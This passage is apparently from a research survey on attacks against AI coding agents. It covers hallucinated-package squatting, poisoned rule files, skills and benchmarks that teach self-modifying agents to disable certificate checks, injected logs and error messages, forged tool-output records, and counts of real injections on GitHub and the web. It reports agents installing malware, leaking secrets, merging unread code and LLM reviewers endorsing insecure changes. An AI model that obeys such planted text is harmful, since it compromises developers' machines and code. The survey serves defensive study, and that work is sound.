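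These rates depend on how researchers decide that a name is invented. The name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package that provides it, so researchers can mistake a real package for an invented one. When Churilov corrected for this and checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate fell by about a fifth from his earlier figures.

The rates also come from models answering questions, not from agents that can search a registry or react to a failed installation. In one control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project needed a package that its documentation never named. All seven models inferred the right name every time. This suggests that working agents invent fewer names than these rates imply, though a test with one well-known package is weak evidence about obscure ones.

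### A random error becomes a chosen one

An invented package name does little damage while it remains unregistered, because the installation fails and the agent or developer looks for the right package. But an adversary who sees a model invent a name can publish malware under it. The next time the model makes the same mistake, the malware is installed. Security specialists call this slopsquatting, a term Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

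The tactic works only if models repeat the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never for 39%. Settings that made the models avoid improbable words didn't reduce the errors, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer.

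A little arithmetic shows why repetition matters more than the overall error rate. Let $h_i$ be the chance that a request leads a model to suggest the nonexistent package $i$. Over $N$ requests, an adversary who has registered the set of names $R$ can expect

$$N\sum_{i \in R} h_i$$

suggestions of malicious packages. If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over a million names, registering a hundred of them would capture only one mistake in 10,000. Real mistakes cluster. The five models in Churilov's study invented 2,282 different names, and all five invented the same 104. Those 104 made up less than 5% of the different names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model suggested an invented package, or 42%.

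This is the clearest case of random error becoming adversarial error. The adversary registers a package name that the model invents, without touching the model, its training data or the project. The model errs as often as before, but the error now points to malware. Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until somebody registers it, and after that the malware passes the check.

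Registries limit how many of these names an adversary can use. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed over 100 shared Python names, but PyPI's security team found that PyPI's rules left only 41 of them open to registration. Another four names, on npm, use a prefix that one organisation controls.

Few people seem to be registering the rest. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them, and researchers also reserve such names to protect others. The list of shared names was public by mistake for six months, and its names were registered no more often than unpublished names. However, the comparison was too small to detect an increase unless the rate had risen from about 1% to more than 10%.

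A name can also be dangerous because it once belonged to malware. The models suggested at least 23 such names, and the registries had already removed the malware.

### Steering the choice of package

An attacker can use the text an agent reads to make exploitable mistakes more common. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), innocuous-looking text in a skill raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented packages from 4.5% to 79.0% on one set of tasks and from 3.5% to 57.8% on another. The effect also appeared in three working agents, including Claude Code, and sometimes led them to install a package.

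*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* describes PackHallu, an attack that uses altered rule files to make a coding agent import a particular package. Wang, Jiang and colleagues built substitutes that did the same job as well-known packages but also carried a harmless marker. In the main experiment, they tested the OpenHands agent with five open-weight models. On average, the agent imported the substitute in 79% of tasks where it would normally have used the genuine package. Among tasks where the agent's normal program would have worked, the finished program ran and activated the marker in 68%. With a simpler hand-written instruction, the two figures were 15% and 11%.

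This result seems to differ from that of Santos de Moura and colleagues, who found that poisoned rule files barely affected the security of agents' code. The reason may be that changing a package name is a single concrete edit, whereas the rule files gave general advice against defensive checks. Wang and colleagues also refined their text against the same kind of agent they then attacked, turned off all requests for confirmation and ran their own copy of the registry with the substitutes already in it. Their main figures come from models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how often the largest commercial models would make the same substitution.

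### Skills as dependencies

Like a package, a skill can do harm through both its scripts and its text. One public marketplace lists more than 630,000 skills without requiring a security review.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on skills, in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*. They wrote 81 adversarial skills and used a language model to expand them to 1,070. They put the harmful code in the documentation's examples and configuration templates, where an agent might copy it during an ordinary task. Nearly half of the skills tampered with where a project gets its software. They tested every skill on one task with each of eight combinations of harness and model.

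Qu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent either wrote the harmful code or configuration without running it, or wrote it and ran it. The table gives each outcome as a share of all 1,070 skills. Many runs crashed or timed out, so the last column excludes them and gives the share of the remaining runs with either outcome.

| Harness and model | Wrote only | Wrote and ran | Either | Errors | Either, errors left out |
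|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 2.3% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 14.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% | 1.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 20.5% | 1.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 11.2% | 10.7% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 25.1% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 6.4% | 27.1% | 33.5% | 10.1% | 37.3% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% | 27.0% | 64.5% | 76.1% |
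| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 4.2% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 15.0% |

Codex looks safest when all runs are counted, at 11.6%, but most of its runs failed for technical reasons. When only finished runs are counted, it had the third-highest rate. That rate is uncertain too, because the failed runs may have differed from the finished ones, so the results don't support a reliable ranking of Codex against the others.

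An agent that runs harmful code has carried out a hijacked action, and the damage may be immediate. If it only writes the code, it leaves a steered program or a poisoned setting in the project, where a reviewer might find it or a developer might later run it. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these failures. The total success rates of GLM-4.7 in OpenHands and Sonnet in Claude Code differ by a factor of about 2.5, but the shares of skills whose code they ran differ by a factor of almost 12.

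The harness strongly affected whether harmful code ran. Sonnet ran the code from 25 skills in Claude Code and from 115 in OpenHands, yet it had refused only five of those 115 in Claude Code. Even if all the executions and errors in Claude Code were among the other 110, Sonnet must have written the harmful code from at least 78 skills in both harnesses but run it only in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that a model with strong safety training makes the harness's protection nearly redundant. That may be true of refusals, but it seems not to hold for execution, given these counts.

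Sonnet in Claude Code ran 2.3% of the poisoned examples and none of the explicit instructions that the researchers tried in their place. The 2.3% is the share of skills that succeeded, not the success rate of any one skill. The researchers repeated each apparent success at least three times and kept it only if most of the repeats agreed, so the 25 skills that succeeded worked fairly reliably. An adversary who tests skills in advance would publish one of those and discard the rest.

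One skill changed where Python looks for packages, and all three models in Claude Code ran its code. Most agents missed the same kind of attack in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

### Between the laboratory and a developer's machine

All these experiments leave out some of the work an adversary has to do. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer has already installed the poisoned skill and that the agent has loaded it. Their standard request also describes the skill to use. In practice, the poisoned skill would compete with hundreds of thousands of others. Bagmar and Saraf start with a project whose setup files the adversary has already changed, although a maintainer might have rejected that change.

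The test registries also had no moderators. Public registries remove malware, block some names and sometimes replace a malicious package with a harmless placeholder. A package removed within hours reaches only the agents that install it before then, however often agents would choose it in an experiment. None of these studies measures how long a malicious package would survive, so their percentages can't be converted into a number of victims. Removal doesn't repair machines that have already installed the package or stop models from suggesting its name.

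Many companies don't let their developers install packages from public registries. As Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Package Hallucinations*, these companies run internal repositories and pay others to vet the contents. An agent confined to such a repository couldn't install a newly registered package that nobody had approved, whatever name the model produced. This protection depends on the vetting and on the agent being unable to add another source. Most of the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested could add one, and did when a project's files contained instructions to do so.

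## Experiments on test data, benchmarks and tool output

A company can restrict an agent to vetted packages, but the agent still has to run tests and read the results. A poisoned manual only works if the model accepts its claims, follows its instructions or copies from it. A bad test can work without any of these, because the agent keeps revising its program until the test passes. If only flawed code can pass, the agent has to write flawed code or fail the test.

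### Tests as a selection pressure

Suppose a share $f$ of an agent's drafts contain a certain flaw. Flawed drafts pass the tests with probability $u$, and sound drafts pass with probability $v$. Among the drafts that pass, the flawed share is

$$\frac{fu}{fu + (1-f)v}$$

If the flaw doesn't affect whether code passes the tests, $u = v$ and the share stays at $f$. If sound code can never pass, $v = 0$ and the share is 100%, however rarely the agent makes the mistake. An agent that produces the flaw in 5% of its drafts would need 20 independent attempts on average to pass a test that accepts only flawed code. A real agent would probably need fewer, because the error messages help it work out what to change.

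Tests that nobody has tampered with also influence which code gets accepted, but they select only for the properties they measure. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote network software with no adversary involved. One model, Kimi-2.6, wrote three programs that reassemble data packets from fragments. All three passed every test the model had been given, yet 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. The tests checked whether the programs reassembled packets correctly, but not whether they rejected overlapping fragments. When the model also received a full security specification, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

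Test feedback may even make code less secure. Attacks on web-forwarding programs written by another model succeeded 25% of the time when the model worked without tests and 42% of the time when it could run tests and repair its code. But each figure comes from about 12 attacks, so the difference is two attacks and could easily be due to chance.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In an ordinary agent, a bad test affects the program the agent is working on, but the test can do more lasting damage if the agent also uses its test scores to change itself. A self-modifying coding agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks, studies the record of its attempts, edits its harness (its own tools or instructions) without changing the model's weights, and then tries again.

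Roesner and Kohno tested whether a poisoned benchmark could give such an agent a bad habit that later versions would inherit, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. In their test, the adversary controls the benchmark and its scoring, but not the agent or the model. The adversary might publish a new benchmark or circulate an altered copy of a known one.

They studied three research systems:

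- The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves itself by writing code, such as new tools. It keeps a family tree of versions and usually builds on those with high scores.
- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) rewrites the instructions for its coding component. Three reviewers, all language models with different prompts, examine each proposed change.
- Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM, has one agent that does the tasks and another that rewrites the instructions for both.

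As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses these systems to write production software.

The original DGM resisted the attack. Its prompt asks for general improvements, such as better file editing, and discourages changes that suit only one benchmark. In early runs, the agent never built a tool that could spread a flaw. The DGM's developers wanted to prevent over-specialisation, so the protection against poisoning was probably accidental. The researchers then removed those instructions from the prompt and encouraged the agent to build tools that write reusable code. The DGM results below therefore show how a less careful design might fail, rather than a successful attack on the published system. SICA and Hyperagents needed no such prompt changes.

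### Which flaws spread

The researchers began with five kinds of flaw and made a poisoned and a clean set of five comparable Python tasks for each. They ran cheap trials on the altered DGM with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, to see how far each flaw would spread. To spread, a flaw had to appear in the agent's solutions, then in its plan for a new tool, and then in the tool itself. The table combines the results from both models.

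| Flaw | In solutions to poisoned tasks | In solutions to clean tasks | In plans for a tool | In finished tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 80 | Not tried |
| Running untrusted input as code | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 80 | Not tried |
| Unchecked web redirects | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | Not tried |
| Disabled certificate check | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 21 of 80 | 41 of 48 |
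| Hidden backdoor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 11 of 48 |

Three of the five flaws stopped at the planning stage. The agent's solutions to those poisoned tasks all ran untrusted input as code, but when it planned a reusable tool for the same job, it nearly always asked for a safe version. It is evidently much easier to get an agent to write a flaw once to pass a test than to adopt it as general practice.

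The disabled certificate check got furthest. A program that fetches a page over HTTPS normally checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. In the poisoned tasks, every test server had a self-signed certificate, which no outside authority has signed, so any program that kept the check on failed the task. The only way to pass was to turn the check off, which developers sometimes have good reason to do on internal servers. The clean tasks were identical except that the servers had trusted certificates.

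Each step towards the unsafe behaviour looks reasonable. The agent fails a task, reads the certificate error, turns off the certificate check and passes. To raise its score, it then saves the workaround as a tool or a standing instruction. But it applies the workaround far too widely, turning off the check even when someone later asks for a function that fetches an ordinary public page. Anyone who can intercept the connection can then read or alter the traffic.

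### Results on neutral tasks

To measure the habit, the researchers gave the evolved agents ten new tasks involving public sites with valid certificates. Nothing in these tasks suggested turning off the certificate check. Each agent did every task three times, producing 30 programs. The table shows how many programs lacked the check for each run of the self-improvement process.

| System | Model | After poisoned tasks | After clean tasks |
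|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| DGM, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | None reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The 30 programs from one evolved agent share the same tools or instructions, so they are not 30 independent tests of the attack, and counting runs is more informative. The attack succeeded in 7 of 11 poisoned runs, including all five on SICA and Hyperagents. This is strong evidence that the attack can work, but 11 runs are too few to estimate how often it would work on other systems.

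The failures had different causes. In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned off the check by default, but it never used the tool. In the DGM, Sonnet 4.5 kept the check on by default, and the resulting agents solved only 20% and 40% of the poisoned tasks. A model can therefore avoid following a bad test, but it gets a low score. The same model followed the bad tests under both of the other systems, so its behavior depended on the harness. The three systems differ in too many ways for the study to show which part of the harness mattered.

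The seven contaminated agents also left out the check in tasks where the download was incidental, such as looking for a software update. The check was missing from 101 of 105 programs when the task description mentioned HTTPS, and from 92 of 105 when the only hint was the web address.

Other flaws spread less reliably. The backdoor made a program return all its records instead of one when a request contained a certain keyword. When the poisoned tasks included the backdoor but did not require it, it never appeared in neutral tasks. When the tests required it, it appeared in 12 of 30 programs from one DGM run with Qwen and in none from the other. SICA and Hyperagents never adopted it. The models tended to treat the backdoor as specific to one project, whereas code that disables a certificate check is familiar.

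Roesner and Kohno later tried two more familiar flaws, with one run per system. One skips the signature check on web tokens, which lets an attacker forge the data inside them. It appeared in 43 of 48 neutral programs from the altered DGM, 15 of 48 from SICA and 35 of 48 from Hyperagents. The other loads configuration files unsafely. The altered DGM did this in all 30 programs, while SICA used a less dangerous but still risky setting in 9 of 30 and Hyperagents did so in 23 of 30.

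### Removing the habit

The agents continued to omit the certificate check after the researchers removed the poisoned benchmark. The researchers let one contaminated agent from each system continue improving itself on other tasks. The table shows how many of 30 neutral programs still lacked the check afterwards.

| Later tasks | DGM, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
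| Clean certificate tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark, plus one certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks gave the agent no reason to drop the habit, because a program that skips the check still works with a trusted server. The failure of the security benchmark is more surprising. Its certificate task did not mention HTTPS, so the agent often solved the task without using the bad tool or instruction and had little reason to remove either.

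Only the tasks designed around this flaw helped much, and a defender would have to discover the flaw before writing them. Even with those tasks, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA limited the instruction to self-signed certificates, and the DGM added a safe tool but kept the unsafe one.

Review by other models was also unreliable. In the runs with Qwen, SICA's three reviewers endorsed the habit, and their objections were about complexity and testing. With Sonnet 4.5, the component that proposes changes called the habit a "security anti-pattern" and suggested a more limited rule, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the bad instruction remained.

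The researchers then added a fourth reviewer, told to veto insecure changes. In the first round it approved the change, partly because strict checking would fail the tests, and half of the neutral programs lacked the check. In the next round it objected, and all of the neutral programs were safe. This single trial gives little idea of how well such a reviewer would work in general, but the first decision shows that test scores can influence the reviewer as well as the agent.

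A conventional code scanner would detect this flaw more easily, since the contaminated agents turned off the check quite openly. Every task in this study's poisoned benchmarks pushed agents towards the same flaw, and nobody has shown whether a few such tasks hidden among hundreds of clean ones would have the same effect.

### Test files and sample data in ordinary agents

Most developers use agents that don't rewrite themselves, and there is little evidence on how poisoned test material affects those agents. Si and Zhang showed that changing one example can steer a language model, but only on small tasks built to be fragile. The experiments on ordinary agents below measured whether an agent ran hostile code or followed planted instructions. None tested whether changing an expected result in a real project's tests led the agent to write a flawed program.

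Zhu and colleagues come closest to a realistic setting, although they measured stolen secrets rather than the code the agent wrote. They planted code in the test files for three of their four tasks, so the poison's location can't explain why running the tests was so much riskier than fixing a bug. In one project, the agent noticed a suspicious setup script while installing the software and flagged it before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read a poisoned helper file, ran it, and went on fixing and rerunning tests without comment.

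Sample data can also contain instructions, though agents seem to follow them less often there than in documentation. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the same instructions in different files of ten coding projects and counted only runs in which the agent read them. Across seven harmful goals, GPT-5.4 complied an average of 26% of the time when the instructions were in a README, 10% when they were in a data file and 6% when they were in a code file. The goal mattered at least as much as the location. When the instructions were in data files, GPT-5.4 complied 30% of the time if the goal was reconnaissance and never if it was deleting files.

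Data files may still be more than a minor risk despite a low compliance rate, because some agents read them far more often than documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in under 5% of its runs, but it opened code and data files in 77% to 88%. Still, this experiment tested whether text could persuade an agent, so it provides little evidence about how a wrong test result would affect one.

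### Logs and build output

Many applications log the input that caused an error, so people with no access to a project can get text into its logs. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested eight models as debugging agents that read cloud logs, error reports and build output. Shah wrote 32 entries containing harmful commands, gave each to every model five times, and intercepted the commands before they could run. The models issued the planted command word for word in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B).

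Llama also issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so it was apparently quick to act on almost anything it read. Sonnet 4.6 never copied the planted command, but in 19.4% of the attack trials it issued a dangerous command of its own. It never did so with harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it.

When the prompt told the agents to investigate without fixing anything, they issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials with every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30%. That instruction suits a debugging agent better than a coding agent, which usually has to make the fix. The agents also worked in a simulated setting, and Shah wrote all the entries by hand, so the rates are a rough guide at best.

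### Error messages from a live service

An error message is harder to ignore when it responds to something the agent has just done. Fu and colleagues call their version of this attack Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection, or CARI. The adversary controls a component that the agent's program has to use, such as a colleague's server or a shared testing service. When a request fails, the component returns a plausible explanation along with harmful repair advice. The adversary is entitled to report the component's faults, but not to change files or read secrets on the developer's machine.

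The experiment that put identical text in a static file and in an error message also put it in a passive log. GPT-5.4-mini acted on the text in the log 35.6% of the time, more often than in the file but far less often than in the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2% in the file, 57.8% in the log and 97.8% in the error message. Each figure comes from 45 trials. The researchers directed the agent to the relevant material every time, so differences in what the agents read can't explain the gap.

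In the main test, five models worked on a small to-do-list application in four programming languages. All ten harmful outcomes were hijacked actions, such as leaking credentials, installing an untrusted package and deleting the agent's own history. The attack succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). The agents ran in a simple research harness, and nobody approved their actions.

The attacks succeeded less often against commercial products. In the Python version of the application, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in the research harness to 61.3% in Codex. For Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Both products completely blocked two of the ten outcomes, changing file permissions and adding a login key. But when the researchers reworded the messages to describe the operations less explicitly, those two attacks succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials.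 The products apparently reacted partly to the wording of the messages, not just to the danger of the operations.

Warning the agents about misleading error messages helped little. With a general warning, the attack still succeeded in 94.7% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy against specific kinds of action cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but it also made the agents refuse legitimate work. Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of comparable harmless requests, and GPT-5.4-mini only 20.7%.

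A live component can also repeat its message whenever the agent tries again. In one test the false advice was to keep retrying, and successful attacks with a target of 100 retries used between 491 and 4,755 times as many tokens as the normal task. Larger projects exchange similar messages with servers and testing services, but they also have access controls and other safeguards that the to-do-list application lacked, so the rates might be quite different in those projects.

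### False records of what happened

A false record can make a harmful action look like part of the agent's job, whereas following false advice still requires the agent to do something unusual. In one demonstration of agent data injection by Choi and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed code change and merge it if it is sound. The stranger's description of the change contains text that resembles tool output. The agent treats this text as evidence that it has already inspected the code and found it harmless, so it merges the real code without reading it.

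The attack works because a language model infers the structure of its context from patterns in the text. Conventional software separates records by exact rules, but a model may accept an imitation of that structure even when it breaks the rules. In separate tests of six models, such imitations succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts with a common structured data format and in 33.3% to 100% with web-page data.

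The demonstration worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent), which shows that the attack is possible on those products but not how often it would succeed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. The merge is a hijacked action, but the result is similar to that of a steered program because the adversary's code ends up in the project with the agent's approval.

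All three products asked the user for permission before merging. But the reasoning they displayed relied on the same false record, so the merge looked safe to the user as well. A developer could have seen the real code by opening the proposed change separately, but would then have been doing the review meant for the agent.

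## Counts of adversarial text on public platforms

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers put the adversarial content where the agent would find it. A developer's risk also depends on how often real adversaries do this. In 2026, several groups tried to count adversarial text on GitHub, on the open web and in the collections from which developers install skills.

### The GitHub census

The most relevant count for coding agents is the November 2026 census by Nakibly and Babo. They examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and comments, along with the READMEs of the two million most-starred projects. The 142.7 million items include every public issue and pull request that people and agents opened from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. The rest, including all the comments, came from an archive of GitHub activity going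 back to August 2025.

A search of one month of GitHub text for 3,721 known attack phrases left 123 matches after text from review tools and project owners was excluded, and 116 of those were false alarms. Some people had used similar wording by coincidence, while others were reporting a vulnerability or testing a filter. Programmers often discuss prompt injection on GitHub, so a keyword search mostly finds that discussion. It also misses attacks that use other words or languages.

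They therefore looked for text that GitHub doesn't display, whatever its wording. About 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained some. A small, fast language model screened these for text aimed at AI agents and selected 34,448, and a stronger model kept 13,141 of those. Many projects have templates with hidden notes, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request, and 7,890 of the 13,141 items contained only template text. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and accepted 2,281.

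The models had labelled 1,019 of those 5,251 items as attacks, about 24 times as many as the manual review found. The reviewers agreed on only 32 of the 1,019 and found another 11 under a different label, for a total of 43.

The review could not recover anything the models had wrongly discarded. The screening model later followed some of the same attacks in a test, so a well-made attack might have caused it to label the text harmless. The researchers marked the text as data and told the model never to follow it, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

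### Mostly notes to a project's own agents

In two thirds of the findings (1,519), projects were instructing or coordinating their own agents. For example, one agent leaves a hidden note that it has taken a task, so that others skip it. Another 374 findings steered what an agent writes, often by setting the language of an AI reviewer's comments, and 345 set rules for contributors' agents, such as leaving one section of a form for a person to fill in.

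Only 43 findings (2%) were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text that tries to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. Among the two million READMEs, 107 contained hidden text aimed at agents, and four of those were attacks. The four were two distinct attacks, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of the same project. A further 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects contained none.

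The table covers new issues and pull requests during the four months of complete data.

| Month, 2026 | New items (millions) | Findings per million | Projects' notes to their own agents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 | 7.0 | 35 | 15 |
| July | 22.0 | 9.2 | 84 | 5 |
| August | 24.8 | 14.7 | 86 | 8 |
| September | 29.4 | 15.4 | 297 | 4 |

The rate of hidden text aimed at agents more than doubled, but attacks showed no clear increase. Eleven of June's 15 attacks were copies of one issue that a single account posted on one day. Without them, the monthly attack counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4, which are too small to show a trend.

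The growth in friendly notes could still help attackers later. In ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment could post the same text. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether agents that read these notes check who wrote them.

### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks were meant to steal an agent's secrets, such as access tokens. Sixteen were meant to make the agent do an unrelated task, such as starring the attacker's projects. The other eight were meant to forge an agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that an issue had already passed review. More than half of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's set-up.

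Only one of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo describe tried to change the code an agent would write. Nearly all the others tried to hijack the agent's actions. The exception targeted a small game bot whose users can request features, which a coding agent then builds. One user requested a new command along with a hidden function that would award that user a million points, and told the agent to keep the function secret during review.

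That imbalance may partly reflect the method, since the census would have missed false claims and bad examples in plain sight.

Some of the attackers were probably security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an attack has worked. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks anyway, since criminals can use the same services.

### Replaying the attacks

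Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five models, each acting as the kind of agent that the attack targeted. The models could request actions, but none were run. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed all or part of eight attacks (19%). GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models followed none. No model followed an attack once the researchers stripped the HTML comments, but doing so also removes a project's own hidden instructions.

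The one weak result is concerning because seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort new issues, and developers have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every issue. The stronger models sometimes resisted an attack but failed to complete the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and to six even after the hidden text was removed.

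Each model answered each item only once. A score of zero out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Real agents may also use older models, different instructions or several steps. The replay shows that some of these attacks could have worked, but not how many did.

### What the count misses

The census covers only hidden text in a few places on one site. It omits visible text, source code, rule files, private projects, packages and training data. Its coverage of comments was thin because by August 2026 the archive held only about 2% as many issues as the complete crawl recorded.

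The counts also exclude text that disappeared before collection, though this may not leave out many attacks on GitHub. When the researchers checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Eight were gone, but the attacker's own account had removed seven of them. Only one of the attacked projects had deleted the text. Many maintainers close suspicious issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

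### Rare per item, less rare per agent

An agent reads many items, so its chance of meeting an attack is much higher than one in 3.3 million. If a share $p$ of items are attacks and an agent reads $n$ of them at random, the chance that it meets at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx np$$

An agent that reads 100 items on each of 250 working days reads 25,000 a year, which gives it about a 0.75% chance of encountering adversarial text that year. Ten thousand such agents would together have about 75 encounters a year on average.

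But neither attacks nor agents are spread evenly across GitHub. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects of six large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Four were in the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the latest of the four was number 28,901, so at least one in about 7,200 of that project's items was an attack, roughly 450 times the GitHub average. An agent that sorts every new issue in such a project will read every attack posted as an issue, while one that works on an obscure project may never encounter any.

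One poisoned README can reach every agent that visits the project, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of exposure unless one also knows how many agents read each page.

### The open web

Coding agents also read manuals, forum answers and other web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl using 3,963 phrases, and checked the matches by hand, often in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches on two other services brought the total to 15,387. Because those searches specifically targeted suspicious text, the extra cases help describe the injections but can't show how common they are.

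The web study found about 10 injections per million addresses, close to the GitHub study's 16 findings per million items, but the two studies counted different things. The web study counted both visible and hidden text, but only if it contained a familiar phrase. The GitHub study counted only hidden text, whatever its wording.

The purposes also differed. More than half of the web injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Many others were meant to stop companies from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were designed to obtain secrets or other private data, and 157 contained destructive commands. Khodayari and colleagues list no category concerning flaws in code.

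Site operators placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Only 220 (1.8%) came from user contributions, such as forum posts and comments. This low share is mildly reassuring for an agent that looks up programming answers, but a phrase search wouldn't find answers that are simply wrong or text that a site shows only to AI agents.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages with 100 of these injections. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML, which contains clues that text is hidden. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text trials.

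Google's threat intelligence team reported similar motives in April 2026, after searching monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. It found mainly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. Injections that the team classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the team gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 pages or from 5,000 to 6,600.

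### Package registries

A rate for malicious packages is harder to find. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The sample covers 41 releases of 15 packages. The researchers chose the cases from public reports and took only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many, so dividing these counts by the size of the registries wouldn't give a valid rate. Churilov's count of invented package names that someone had registered is closer to a rate, but it doesn't show how many of those packages were malicious.

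Projects exposed to attack are easier to count than attacks. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf estimated how many public projects specify a known-vulnerable version of a common package: about 155,000 for Python, 519,000 for npm and 11,000 for Rust's Cargo. They checked at most 20 packages per ecosystem. Far fewer projects use an untrusted package source, at one to a few thousand per ecosystem. Both kinds of project can be unsafe to install even though nobody has attacked them.

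### Skill marketplaces

For counts of malicious skills, the total number examined is clearer. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They picked out 4,287 with suspicious patterns and ran them in sealed-off environments containing fake credentials. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor was responsible for 54% of these. The registries removed all 157 after the team reported them.

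The true number of attacks was probably higher. In a recheck of a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks, which suggests that about 80 were missed in total. Another 93% contained dormant triggers that had not activated during the one-minute test, so their purpose remained uncertain.

Two later studies, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used different detectors but also ended with human review.

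| Study | Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, Skills.sh, ClawHub | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |

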